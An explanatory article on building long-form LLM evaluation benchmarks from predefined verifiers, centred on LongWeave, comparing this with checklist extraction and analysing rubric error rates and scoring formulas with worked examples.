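# Building evaluation tasks from predefined checkable answers

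## What a test item contains and the two orders in which it can be built

In verifier-first construction, the author of a language model test settles the correct answers first and then produces the question. Most test authors work in the opposite order. They find a document, work out what a good response to it would contain, and store that as the answer key. The order hardly matters when the answer is a single number. It starts to matter when a model has to write several pages, because somebody then has to draw up a list of what those pages should say to serve as the answer key.

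Researchers compare models on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test items. Each item has an input, which the model reads, and a rule for scoring the output, the text the model writes back. For long writing tasks, the input normally contains source material (such as a table, a folder of documents or a program) and constraints, which are requirements the output must meet. Each constraint has a verifier hidden from the model, which is either a stored answer or a short program that inspects the output. An item's verifiers together form its answer key. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses these names for the parts of its benchmark of long writing tasks. Other benchmarks have much the same parts under other names.

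In an invented example, the material is a table of one quarter's sales, in thousands of euros, for a furniture shop with three sellers.

| Seller | Desks | Lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 20 | 10 |
| Baker | 30 | 15 |
| Cole | 10 | 15 |

The model has to write a one-page report on the quarter. Under the three constraints, it must state total sales, name the best seller with the amount sold, and identify which product earned more. The verifiers are "100", "Baker, 45" and "desks, 60 against 40". A simple scoring rule is coverage, the share of required points that the output includes. A report that gives the right total and the right product but names Adams as best seller scores two out of three.

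### Why evaluators split long outputs into points

A grader could instead read the whole report and give it a mark, as teachers do with essays, but readers can disagree widely about the mark. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 essays by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. Of the essays, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and the median correlation between two readers was .31, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The study set out to expose differences of opinion and left the grading uncontrolled, so trained graders with a shared standard could agree more.

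Language models, called model judges in this role, now do much of this grading. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judge configurations with experts on long outputs that the experts had already judged, averaging over 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Judges that received no list of criteria and no reference answer matched the experts about 53% of the time on average, when guessing between two texts would give 50%. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose molecular orientation was uncertain. The response spent about 12,000 tokens on field simulation in general and only a few sentences on the orientation problem. The judge gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Length alone does not explain such failures, since on some of the datasets the judges did no worse with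 longer texts. Stronger models have since come out, so the percentages may have changed.

Long texts are hard to grade partly because they are seldom entirely right or wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) examined biographies written by language models and found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not, so even grading sentence by sentence was too coarse. The paper instead broke each biography into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checked them one at a time. Two texts that would both get zero under an all-or-nothing rule scored 66.7% and 10% with this method.

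As Min and colleagues point out, this method penalizes false statements but not omissions, because the points it checks come from the output. A model that writes only three true sentences about a person gets full marks. To detect omissions, a grader needs a list of expected points from another source.

Such lists are now common. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, survey them and describe the most detailed kind as one where each item settles "whether" and never "how much". *DEER* (2025) applies 101 fixed items to expert reports, arguing that broad criteria let a model judge choose what to attend to and so miss subtle errors. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) has 2,593 criteria and reports that agreement between model judges and people rose by about 20 percentage points when a plain yes or no replaced a three-level scale with partial credit. *DRBench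 Pro* (2026) adopted yes/no scoring for the same reason, after a comparison on 3,695 judgments from 12 reports. Some of that gain comes simply from having fewer labels, because on the agreement measure both papers use, a judge guessing among equally common labels would score about 0.5 with two labels and 0.33 with three.

The best evidence that splitting improves grades comes from *Summary of a Haystack* (Laban, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024), in which four annotators checked summaries against a fixed list of expected points. Their coverage scores correlated at 0.77, far above the essay readers' 0.31, although the annotators had an easier task because they looked for given points while the essay readers judged merit. Other results are mixed. When Chen and colleagues tested model judges on long outputs, explicit criteria raised the judges' agreement with experts from 55% to 71% on one set of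 research reports but made the judges slightly worse on medical reviews. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that selective use of yes/no checklists improved some comparisons between two responses but brought no dependable gain when a judge scored a single response. Splitting also leaves out anything the list doesn't mention, such as whether the report is well organised, so a list's value depends largely on how good its points are.

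### One item, two orders

Suppose the furniture shop is real and its accountant wrote a report on the quarter at the time. A benchmark author can build an answer key by reading that report and listing what a good report should say. This is checklist extraction, and either a person or a model can do the reading.

The checklist can go wrong in several ways. The reader may miss the sentence comparing desks with lamps and so leave out a point, which is a failure of the checklist's coverage. The reader may also write "Baker sold the most of both products" when the accountant wrote only that Baker led overall, and Baker and Cole actually tied on lamps. That is a failure of faithfulness, the share of extracted points that the source text supports. The checklist can also be flawed when the reader makes no mistake. If the accountant remarked that Cole had a poor quarter by his own standards and the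 reader copies this accurately, every model will lose a point for leaving out something that the table does not contain.

In the reversed order, the author starts by writing down three facts instead of taking them from an accountant's report: sales came to 100, Baker led with 45, and desks brought in 60 against 40 for lamps. Each fact becomes a constraint, and a program fills in a table that satisfies all three. The six cells must add up to 100, Baker's two cells must add up to 45 while Adams and Cole each stay below 45, and the desk column must add up to 60. The table printed above meets these constraints, but so do many others, so the author can keep producing new tables for the same answer key. Nobody has to read anything to obtain the verifiers, because the author wrote them before the table existed.

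### The argument for reversing

Xiao and colleagues accept that long outputs need to be split into points, but they object to extracting these checklists from raw materials, which they call "error-prone and hard to control". They propose starting with the verifiers and building the rest of the item from them.

The complaint about control is mostly about how specific the points are. "Discusses the sales staff" is so broad that two graders can disagree over whether a report does it, while a very detailed list makes the grader check every corner case. They say that automatic extraction tends to yield claims too broad or too trivial to be worth checking, and that lists experts design by hand tend to be incomplete. They want both control and realism, and they think tests with purely synthetic tasks avoid these problems but are usually less realistic.

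Other researchers reached the same remedy for different reasons. Laban and colleagues were responding to the poor state of summary evaluation. It often depended on low-quality reference summaries, and in one earlier study that they cite, the best automatic measure of content coverage correlated at just 0.37 with human judgment. They decided which facts a summary should contain and then had a model write documents containing them. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026), from the software company Kamiwaza AI, adds the cost of human annotation and the danger that a published test leaks into later models' training data. If a test leaks, a generator can produce new documents to replace the old ones. This argument is separate from the one about extraction errors, because it would hold even if extraction never made a mistake.

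The claim about errors is empirical, and it could be false or true only in some cases. Xiao and colleagues ran 23 models on their finished benchmark, but they did not compare the errors in an extracted checklist with those in one fixed in advance. Their conclusion follows only if extraction errors are common enough to change scores and can't be easily fixed by a second reader or a check against the source. The reversed procedure must also not introduce errors that are just as bad. A table generator can have a bug, and a model writing a document around a planted fact, one the author includes because the answer key requires it, can omit or garble that fact. Reversal also doesn't prevent grading errors, since a person or a model judge still has to read the tested model's report and decide whether it names Baker.

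### Strict and loose senses

"Verifier-first" can refer to two procedures. Let *g* be the calculation that gets the answers from the data. In the strict sense, the author picks the answers *v* and then looks for data *x* such that *g(x) = v*. The shop table was made this way. In the loose sense, a program samples a hidden state *s*, which is a structured record such as a database or a log of events. The program then computes both the material *r(s)* and the answers *g(s)*, where *r* converts the record into something a model can read, so the author doesn't pick the answers.

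In a loose version of the shop item, the author would start from tendencies, for example that Baker closes larger deals and that desks are popular this year. The program draws two hundred transactions in line with those tendencies, stores them, adds them up into a table for the tested model, and computes the best seller from the same log. The best seller will usually be Baker, but chance will occasionally put Cole ahead, and the program will then correctly store Cole as the answer. The author sets the odds but doesn't learn the answer until the program has computed it.

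Working backwards from an answer gives exact control over what the item tests, but somebody has to find data that produce the answer, and this gets harder as *g* gets more complicated. Working forwards from a sampled state needs only ordinary calculation. Roig first fills a database with invented leases, then generates the lease documents from templates and computes the answers with database queries, such as the total monthly rent of all the leases that one landlord holds in a given month. Planning dozens of leases backwards from such totals would be tedious. However, some sampled states are useless, because two sellers are tied or the table contains nothing worth reporting, and the author has to filter them out.

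Xiao and colleagues describe their method as one that begins with predefined verifiers, but their benchmark contains items built in both orders. In the sales-report task, a script samples settings and biases, generates the transactions, and only then computes the conclusions that a report should state. In the news-writing task, the correctly styled statements exist before any article does.

In both the strict and loose procedures, nobody has to recover the answer from finished text. This feature identifies the approach better than the word "reverse", which is also used for other methods. *RAVEL* (2026), for example, calls its method "Reverse-Construction". It collects finished professional writing, including essays, reports and contracts, and annotators work back with a model's help to the instruction that each text could have answered. The reference comes before the instruction, but it is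 a long text, so anyone who wants a list of checkable points still has to extract them from it, as with the accountant's report.

One item can also combine both orders. *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark from ServiceNow Research, has AI agents write reports for invented companies from public web pages and private company files. For the public side, a model extracts business-relevant findings from a real web page and human reviewers filter them. For the private side, a model drafts the findings, people revise them, and the pipeline then generates the emails, chats and slide decks that contain them. A good report needs findings from both sides. A mistake in the answer key would come from a misread web page on the public side, and from a generated file that doesn't contain its finding on the private side.

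## Extracting a checklist from a source text

To extract a checklist, a benchmark author chooses a text that already contains a good answer, splits it into points, and drops duplicates and unimportant points. Language models now do most of the splitting. A grader then checks each tested model's output for the remaining points. In the furniture shop, the accountant's report was the source text. Real benchmarks have used web pages, summaries of court cases, clinical notes and academic surveys.

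### Where the points come from

FActScore, the method that Min and colleagues applied to biographies, takes its points from the output under test. If *A* is the set of atomic facts in an output *y*, and *C* is the knowledge source, the score is

*f(y)* = (number of facts in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of facts in *A*).

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind this formula: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and information in the source neither conflicts nor overlaps. VeriScore, a 2024 method that Xiao and colleagues cite, checks the claims with a search engine instead of a fixed source, but neither method uses an answer key.

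Answer keys for questions that need more than a one-line answer go back at least to 2003, when assessors at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, began writing lists of "nuggets". A nugget is a fact that a grader can mark as present or absent in an answer. The assessors wrote the lists by hand after reading the relevant documents.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) automates this procedure with a program named AutoNuggetizer. The test queries come from search engine logs, and one is about how African rulers contributed to the triangle trade. A model first selects relevant passages from a large web collection. GPT-4o then reads through these passages, updating a list of points as it goes. It is instructed to list at most 30 points of up to 12 words each, avoid redundancy and favor the more interesting information. GPT-4o then labels each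 point "vital" or "okay", and the program keeps the top 20. To grade a system's answer, GPT-4o marks each point as supported, partly supported or not supported. The main score is the share of vital points that the answer fully supports.

Merging gets laborious when the source is long, because any two points might be duplicates and 100 points make 4,950 pairs. *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) extracts rules from policy documents, such as Wikipedia's 15,000-word policy on neutrality. Its pipeline gives each rule a few topic tags and compares only rules that share a tag. A model then classifies each pair as duplicate, overlapping, conflicting or unrelated, and the pipeline merges only the duplicates.

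### Letting experts choose the headings

Whereas AutoNuggetizer uses GPT-4o to decide what matters, *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) relies on experts. It has 1,050 test items in 11 tasks, and for each task experts wrote or checked a rubric that serves as a list of headings. The rubric for summarising a court case has 26 headings, such as the remedy sought, and took more than ten hours to write.

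Each test item also has a reference answer written by a person. For most tasks, GPT-4o copies out what the reference says for each heading, or writes "N/A" if it finds nothing. Qwen2.5-72B does the same with the tested model's output, and GPT-4o compares the two lists heading by heading. Experts work on the rubric only once, because the same headings apply to all hundred court cases.

Academic surveys are harder, because they are long and each covers different ground. In *DeepSynth-Eval*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a model the papers that a published survey cites and ask it to write the survey from them. They say that extracting a detailed checklist directly from such a long document often misses points or adds ones that the survey doesn't make, but they give no rate for either problem.

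To fix this, they have a model first list the survey's topics, using its section headings and content, and then extract points for one topic at a time. They treat the survey's organisation separately. The model finds an anchor, such as a table of datasets. It then writes an instruction to produce a table with those columns, and extracts a set of points from the cells. This half of the benchmark comes close to verifier-first construction because each instruction is written to match its points, although the points still come from a real text.

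Six computer science experts then edited and screened the results. They started with 322 candidate tasks and kept 129 after one round and 96 after another. Some of the rejected tasks had instructions so detailed that they gave the answers away. Others had points based on the ticks and crosses in a table, without enough context to check them. The remaining tasks have about 200 points each.

### How a list goes wrong

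When a checklist misses a point, no grader looks for it, so the harm goes unnoticed. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compare rubrics written by models with rubrics written by human experts, both from the user's request alone. One user wanted Java code that converts any SQL database query into a MongoDB query, in "all the cases". The experts' rubric required the response to admit that this is unrealistic. The model's rubric did not, and the judge using it preferred a partial converter that claimed to handle everything over a response that stated its limits and delivered a working subset. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a rubric lacks an essential criterion and a factual error goes undetected.

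An unsupported point rewards a statement that the source gives no grounds for. Another user in *RubricBench* asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic for whatever rate the response assumed, so a response that made up a 3% rate passed and one that asked for the missing rate failed.

Spurious criteria are a different problem, since they may describe something sensible that the task didn't require. The rubric for the SQL request required a particular parsing library that the user hadn't mentioned. It isn't always clear whether a criterion is spurious. In *WebCoderBench*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had three models propose checklists for web applications, and human experts merged and validated them. Their sample request is for a timer that plays a sound when it finishes, and the checklist also requires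 pause and reset buttons. Most people would expect those on a timer, but the request doesn't mention them.

Points can also be too broad or too narrow. An example in the ExpertLongBench judge's instructions has the heading "Dates of All Decrees", under which the reference lists 17 dates. An answer with 15 of them fails the heading, just as an answer with none would. The human-edited list for the triangle trade query, by contrast, has one point for selling slaves to European traders and three separate points for selling war captives, criminals and debtors. A sample answer that described the trade only in general terms got the first point and missed the other three. If all points counted equally, this one topic would have four times the weight of an ordinary point. AutoNuggetizer's main score avoids this here because the three detailed points are only labelled "okay".

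Duplicates also distort the weights. In one of the automatic lists for the same query, one point is that the rulers' involvement was crucial for the transatlantic slave trade, and another is that their cooperation enabled large-scale slave trade. GPT-4o included both despite instructions to avoid redundancy. Both are vital, so an answer that makes this claim once can get credit twice.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a paper on medical benchmarks, uses much the same classification. Its categories are missing criteria, redundant criteria, criteria that bundle several requirements, and criteria that are too rigid or grade the wrong thing.

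Even a flawless checklist can be unfair if the input doesn't indicate what is on it. Ruan and colleagues tested this on their longest task, writing a statement of facts for a legal appeal from court transcripts. With a general prompt, GPT-4o scored 6.2% on F1, which combines precision and recall, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 7.9%. Adding the full rubric to the prompt raised their scores to 32.5% and 28.6%. Much of the original failure therefore came from the prompt not specifying which facts were on the checklist, although both models still missed most of them when given the rubric.

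### Measured error rates

To measure these errors, a researcher needs something to compare the list with. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares the generated rubric with a reference rubric and counts the reference criteria that are missing, the generated criteria that match nothing in the reference, and the repetitions. When there is no reference list, the researcher has to check the list against the source text.

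Ruan and colleagues did the latter for two tasks. Two model judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared GPT-4o's entries with the reference answers. An entry had full coverage if it captured all the important information the reference gave under that heading, and it was faithful if the reference supported everything in it. An entry counted only if both judges approved.

| Task | Coverage | Faithfulness |
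|---|---|---|
| Summaries of court cases | 90.3% | 94.8% |
| Clinical notes | 94.3% | 97.9% |

These figures probably overstate GPT-4o's performance somewhat. The judges were told to mark every "N/A" as both complete and faithful, so if GPT-4o overlooked the remedy in a court case and wrote "N/A", the omission counted as a success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may also have been too lenient, since Ruan and colleagues dropped it as a judge in a related test for approving most of what it was given.

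A person also checked the faithfulness of the entries for 30 further examples and scored it at 99.99% for court cases and 95.12% for clinical notes, whereas the model judges had scored the clinical notes higher. Nobody checked coverage by hand. The task was also easier than open-ended extraction, because GPT-4o had the experts' headings as a guide and the references were fairly short, averaging about 1,800 tokens for court cases and 500 for clinical notes.

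Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar figure for checklists that people had already reviewed. Their benchmark, *OCTOBENCH*, tests whether coding agents obey instructions scattered across system prompts, project files and tool descriptions. GPT-5.1 drafted the checklists from records of 16 runs by a reference agent on each task, and people and models reviewed them together. Two annotators then audited a sample of the points and found that over 95% had a clear yes/no answer, rested on explicit evidence, and neither duplicated nor contradicted another point. Some of the rest merged several requirements, relied on unstated rules, or nearly duplicated other points. The audit did not check for missing points.

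Sun and colleagues report scores above 0.94 for faithfulness, coverage and independence on the neutrality policy. The pipeline first marks the passages that contain instructions, and the coverage score measures only whether every marked passage led to a rule, so a passage the model failed to mark doesn't lower the score. Independence is measured indirectly, by whether the rules have different names.

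*RubricBench* reports by far the worst figures. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used five methods to have a model write rubrics from a user's request, then compared them with the experts' rubrics.

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Expert criteria recovered | Criteria matching no expert criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
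| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

The models had no source text and had to work out from the request what a good response needs, so these figures are not error rates for extraction. The researchers had also selected difficult cases, in which the worse response was often longer or better formatted. A criterion that no expert wrote down can still be reasonable. In a separate rating, 17.9% of the models' criteria fell into the lowest category of necessity, compared with 10.1% of the experts' criteria, a much smaller difference than the table suggests.

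Still, Gemini 3 Flash correctly picked the better of two responses only 58% of the time with its own rubrics, compared with 85% with the experts'. Seven models showed gaps of 22 to 28 percentage points, and the stronger ones did little better than the rest. Sampling more rubrics or asking the model to refine them barely helped. CheckEval recovered the most expert criteria, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues think this is because it starts from broad criteria that people wrote. This fits the ExpertLongBench approach of letting experts set the headings.

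The checklist also depends on which model writes it. GER-Eval, a 2026 study cited in the survey by Chen and colleagues, found that rubrics from one model are consistent with each other but differ considerably from those of other models.

### What the errors do to a score

Suppose a source contains 20 true points, and an extractor has 90% coverage and 95% faithfulness. Its checklist then has 18 true points and about one false one. A perfect answer contains all 20 true points and not the false one, so it matches 18 of the 19 items and scores about 95%.

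An answer that leaves out only the two points the extractor missed also scores 95%. If it leaves out two other points instead, it scores 16/19, or 84%, although it is just as complete. An answer that includes the 18 true points on the list and repeats the false one scores 100%, which is higher than the perfect answer's score.

More generally, if a source has *n* true points and the checklist has coverage *c* and faithfulness *f*, the checklist contains *cn* true points and *cn/f* points in total. A perfect answer therefore scores *cn* ÷ (*cn/f*) = *f*. Coverage cancels out, so points missing from the checklist never lower a perfect answer's score.

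This limits what researchers can learn from a common sanity check, grading the source text against its own checklist. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues did this, the original surveys scored 96.1%. They attribute the shortfall mainly to ambiguous wording and errors by the model judge. The result suggests that the checklists contain few unsupported points, but the surveys would have scored just as well if the checklists had missed half of what the surveys covered. An output can also get full marks for a group of points by covering, say, eight out of ten, so a couple of false points in such a group might not lower the score.

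Small error rates matter more when a benchmark needs the entire list to be right. If each of 20 points independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole list has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰). For a list of 200 points, about the size of those in *DeepSynth-Eval*, each point would need a 99.5% chance of being right to give the whole list the same chance.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model judge's errors on different points are independent, but calls the assumption idealised. In *OctoBench*, the faulty points cluster in the parts of the lists about tool descriptions and multi-step workflows. Clustering concentrates the errors in fewer lists. In the extreme case, where each list is either entirely right or entirely wrong, 95% of lists would be flawless.

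*OctoBench* also allows a rough check on how much such faults matter, because one of its scores requires an agent to satisfy every applicable point. Its lists average 33 points. If 5% of points were faulty, independently of one another, and no agent could satisfy a faulty point, agents could fully pass only about 18% of lists of that length. The best model passed 28% of the tasks, so the faults must be rarer, more clustered or less harmful than this calculation assumes.

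Errors in the list matter less when systems are ranked over many questions. Pradeep and colleagues ranked 45 sets of answers twice, once with everything automated and once with human assessors editing the lists and grading by hand. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Over 36 queries combined, tau was 0.887, or about 94% of pairs in the same order, assuming no ties. Within a single query, it averaged only 0.490, or about 75% of pairs. When GPT-4o did the grading but used the assessors' lists, the single-query average rose to 0.662, so a good part of the disagreement came from the lists.

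Averaging across queries helps because an error that favours one system on one query may be offset by an error that favours another system on the next. It doesn't help if the extractor makes the same kind of mistake every time, for instance by choosing points that models from its own family tend to make.

### The case for extraction

An expert who summarises a court case decides which facts matter to other lawyers, and a checklist taken from the summary reflects those decisions. An author who fixes the answers in advance has to decide what matters without a real case to work from. A generated sales table can test only what its author thought to ask, whereas an accountant may have noticed something about a real quarter that no generator would produce. Extraction also works with material that people use, including its irrelevant passages and unresolved details.

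A reviewer can correct many of the errors. At TREC, assessors took about two and a half hours per query to write a list from scratch, and about one hour to edit a 30-point draft by GPT-4o. They had the relevant documents at hand and could add, delete and combine points. The edited lists had 14 points on average, while the fully automatic lists for the same queries had 18.

Missing points are harder for a reviewer to catch than false ones, because they aren't on the page and the reviewer has to search the source for them. Pradeep and colleagues also suggest that the drafts may have anchored the people who edited them. Fully automatic scores agreed better with scores from edited lists (a tau of 0.826) than with scores from handwritten lists (0.727), with 20 queries in each comparison. If the drafts did anchor the editors, some of the agreement between automatic and edited lists comes from their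 shared origin.

Xiao and colleagues give no error rate for extraction in their main text. Other researchers' measurements support their complaint most clearly when a model has to decide what a good response should contain. When a model worked from experts' headings and a short reference text, model judges found faults in about 2% to 10% of the entries, and a person who checked only faithfulness found faults in under 5%. Building the answers first improves accuracy only if it has a lower error rate than extraction.

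## The LongWeave benchmark: generating material, constraint and verifier together

In LongWeave, Xiao and colleagues try to reduce extraction errors by removing the step in which somebody reads a text and lists its points. For most of the benchmark's tasks, a program generates the material, constraints and verifiers in one run. They call this method Constraint-Verifier Evaluation, though in the abstract on the publication page they call it Target-Anchored Evaluation and refer to the constraints as "anchors".

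### The procedure in formulas

An item begins with attribute seeds, written *θ* (theta). These are settings such as how much material to produce, how much reasoning the task needs and how strict the constraints are. A program draws them at random from *Θ*, the space of permitted settings. A generator *f*, which is a script written for one particular task, then turns the settings into an item:

(*X*, *C*, *V*) ← *f*(*θ*), where *θ* ~ *Θ*

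Here *X* is the raw material, *C* the constraints and *V* the verifiers, and the sign ~ means "drawn from". The tested model *L* receives the material, the constraints and a task instruction *I*, and writes an output *O*:

*O* = *L*(*X*, *I*, *C*)

The instruction contains what all items of a task share, for example that the model should act as a business analyst. A scoring function, again specific to the task, compares the output with the verifiers and returns the score *S*:

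*S* = Score(*O*, *V*)

The second formula omits the verifiers because the tested model never receives them. In the first formula, the generator returns the material and the verifiers together, so the verifiers don't come first. Most of the scripts are verifier-first only in the loose sense, because they build a hidden state according to *θ* and then derive both the material and the verifiers from it.

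Xiao and colleagues call the generators deterministic, although several of them make random choices. The description is accurate if *θ* includes the random seed, because the same seed will always produce the same item.

The benchmark has target output lengths of 1k, 2k, 4k and 8k tokens, and the prompt states the target. For longer targets, the scripts also produce more material, such as transactions, facts or lines of faulty code. Only the code and dictionary tasks have a separate length score, but in other tasks a model can still lose points if its output runs over the limit and is cut off.

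### Seven tasks and what comes first in each

Xiao and colleagues apply these formulas to seven tasks. The last column of the table is derived from the paper's descriptions of the generators and does not appear there.

| Task | Material | Constraint | Verifier | Metric | Fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code fixing | Python program with style faults | Repair the faults and keep the program runnable | Flake8, a standard style checker | Runnability, style, length | The style rules; the script then writes faults into a program |
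| Biography | Facts about an invented person | Include every fact | One templated sentence per fact | Coverage | The network of facts |
| Sales report | Table of transactions | Answer the listed questions | Computed answers | Coverage, correctness | Biases, then transactions; the answers come last |
| News article | A topic | Include the listed statements and correct their style | Corrected statements | Coverage, style | The topic; GPT-4o then writes the flawed and corrected statements |
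| Key-value dictionary | None beyond the format rules | Put a given entry at a given position | Script that checks entry, position and format | Existence, length, position | The entry and its position |
| State machine | Table of transition rules | Process an input string from a given state | Script that runs the machine | Share of matching steps | The rules and the input string |
| Paragraph reordering | Paragraphs of an existing text | Undo the shuffling | The original order | Kendall's tau | The original text |

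The dictionary and paragraph tasks are built strictly backwards from an answer. For a dictionary item, the script generates a key and a value of 32 random characters each and picks a position, such as index 12 in a dictionary of 20 entries. The model has to produce the whole dictionary with that entry in the right place. The other 19 entries can be any random strings in the right format, so many different outputs are correct.

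The paragraph-ordering task needs no invented material, because the answer is the text's original order. The texts come from QReCC, a dataset for question answering in conversation. The sample item splits a web page about the implied powers of the US Congress into three pieces. The first piece starts with menu text, and the last ends with the date of the last edit and a legal notice, so a model could place both without following the legal history. If it swapped only the first two pieces, two of the three pairs would be in the right order and one would be wrong, giving a Kendall's tau of (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

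For the state machine, the script fixes a table of rules and an input string, from which the answer can be calculated. The machine has three states, and the table determines the next state from the current state and the input symbol. In the sample item, the machine starts in S0, a 2 takes it to S2, a 0 leaves it there, and another 2 takes it to S1. The model writes out every step with its output signal. The rules in this sample amount to adding up the symbols and taking the remainder after division by three.

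The code task has no stored answer. The script writes a Python program out of assignments, loops, conditions and functions, and at each opportunity it introduces a style fault with a probability of 0.85. The faults range from missing spaces and badly named variables to function defaults that can cause bugs. Flake8 then checks the model's output. An empty file would have no style faults, so Xiao and colleagues also score length and ask a model judge whether the output is a complete attempt at the original program. None of their checks compares the repaired program's behaviour with the original's, so a model could change what the program does without losing points.

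Scripts generate every task except the news task. For that one, Xiao and colleagues took ten categories of rules from a stylebook that many newsrooms follow, published by the Associated Press, a US news agency. GPT-4o writes the topic, a set of statements that break the rules, and a corrected version of each. In their example, "7 apples" becomes "seven apples". The tested model gets the topic, the rules and the flawed statements, and must write an article that includes every statement in correct form. A model judge checks whether each statement appears and whether it follows the rules.

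Xiao and colleagues say that their construction guarantees a link between every pair and its material. In the news task, that guarantee depends on how well GPT-4o knows the stylebook, and some of the statements it offers as flawed contain no visible flaw. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies the paper, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report using no human annotators, so the statements probably had no independent check.

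### How the sales script arrives at its answers

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the sales generator in four steps. First, the script picks one option from each of several lists. In their example, the company will exceed its sales target, and employee EMP019 and Product011 will both do well.

In the second step, the script generates transactions with these biases. It doubles EMP019's chance of being picked as the seller and multiplies the value of EMP019's sales by 1.1 to 1.5. In a company with 20 otherwise equal sellers, EMP019 could expect about 12% of the revenue and each colleague a little under 5%. As with Baker in the furniture shop, EMP019 is likely but not certain to rank first.

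In the third step, the script adds up the transactions by seller, product and so on. It finds total sales of $43,900, of which EMP019 made $22,100, or 50.3%. In the fourth step, it puts these numbers into templates. One template produces both the question of who sold the most, which becomes a constraint, and the answer (EMP019, with the amount and share), which becomes that constraint's verifier.

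The tested model is given the transactions and the questions but no totals. In the sample item, it must write a management report of about 1,024 words that answers 20 questions, including what the average deal size is, how many sellers met their targets and which product sold the most units.

This procedure calculates the answer key instead of relying on a reader to extract a checklist, but a calculation can also be wrong. The illustration gives Product011's sales of 17,500 dollars as 60.1% of the total, when they are 39.9% and everything else makes up 60.1%. The error may exist only in the drawing. But if the script had such a bug, every answer key with a product share would be wrong in the same way, and models would lose points for correct arithmetic. Correcting the script once would repair every item, whereas errors in extracted checklists have to be found one at a time.

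The script must also generate only questions that are answerable from the prompt. For example, it needs the previous period's sales to calculate growth, and that number is in the hidden state. A table of this month's orders would not normally contain it, so a question about growth is fair only if the prompt includes it.

### One biography from facts to score

The biography script generates a main character with a social background, a lifespan and a type, such as scientist, artist or entrepreneur. It then adds other people, organisations, places, works and events, with rules meant to keep the dates compatible. The result is a knowledge graph, a network of facts stored as triples of subject, relation and object. The script selects the part of the graph closest to the main character. The tested model gets the facts in that part as triples, and templates turn the same facts into sentences for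 the judge.

The sample item is about an ambassador named Cathy Allen, and Xiao and colleagues print seven of its triples. The sentences in the middle column show roughly what the templates would produce.

| Triple | Sentence for the judge | In the biography below? |
|---|---|---|
| *A Manifesto for Incubate Impactful E-Markets*, authored by, Cathy Allen | Cathy Allen wrote the manifesto. | Yes |
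| The manifesto, publication year, 1874 | The manifesto came out in 1874. | No |
| Cathy Allen, participated in, Major Promotion (1821) | Cathy Allen took part in the Major Promotion in 1821. | Yes |
| Ashley Bell, birth year, 1961 | Ashley Bell was born in 1961. | Yes |
| Barry Ballard, birth year, 1979 | Barry Ballard was born in 1979. | No |
| Barry Ballard, job, retail merchandiser | Barry Ballard worked as a retail merchandiser. | Yes |
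| Barry Ballard, background, middle class | Barry Ballard came from the middle class. | Yes |

Suppose a model writes this biography: "Ambassador Cathy Allen took part in the Major Promotion of 1821 and wrote *A Manifesto for Incubate Impactful E-Markets*. She was a close friend of Ashley Bell, born in 1961, and of Barry Ballard, a retail merchandiser from a middle-class family." The judge reads it alongside the numbered sentences and returns "true" or "false" for each. Five of the seven are true, so the score is 5/7, or 71.4%.

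The text also describes Bell and Ballard as friends of Allen, which no triple supports and the dates rule out. Xiao and colleagues mention a penalty for fabricated information, but the instructions they print for the judge are only to check whether each fact is present. Coverage is the task's only metric, so the false friendships don't lower the score.

The instructions also tell the judge to ignore style and fluency. A model that copied the triples as a list would get full marks for coverage, although the prompt calls for a coherent narrative. This may be one reason biography scores are among the highest in the benchmark.

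### The harmonic mean

Most of the other tasks have two or three submetrics, and Xiao and colleagues combine them with the harmonic mean so that a strong result on one can't make up for a weak result on another. For *n* submetrics *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

*H* = *n* / (1/*s*₁ + 1/*s*₂ + … + 1/*s*ₙ).

Suppose a sales report addresses 16 of the 20 questions and gets 8 of them right. Coverage is 16/20, or 80%. The judge has to mark unanswered questions as incorrect, so correctness is presumably 8/20, or 40%. The score is 2/(1/0.8 + 1/0.4) = 2/3.75, or 53.3%, whereas an ordinary average would be 60%.

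A second report has the same 8 right answers but also guesses wrongly at the four questions the first one skipped. Coverage rises to 100% and correctness stays at 40%, so the score is 2/(1 + 2.5), or 57.1%, almost four points higher than the first report's. An ordinary average would have risen by ten points, so the harmonic mean reduces the reward for guessing but does not remove it.

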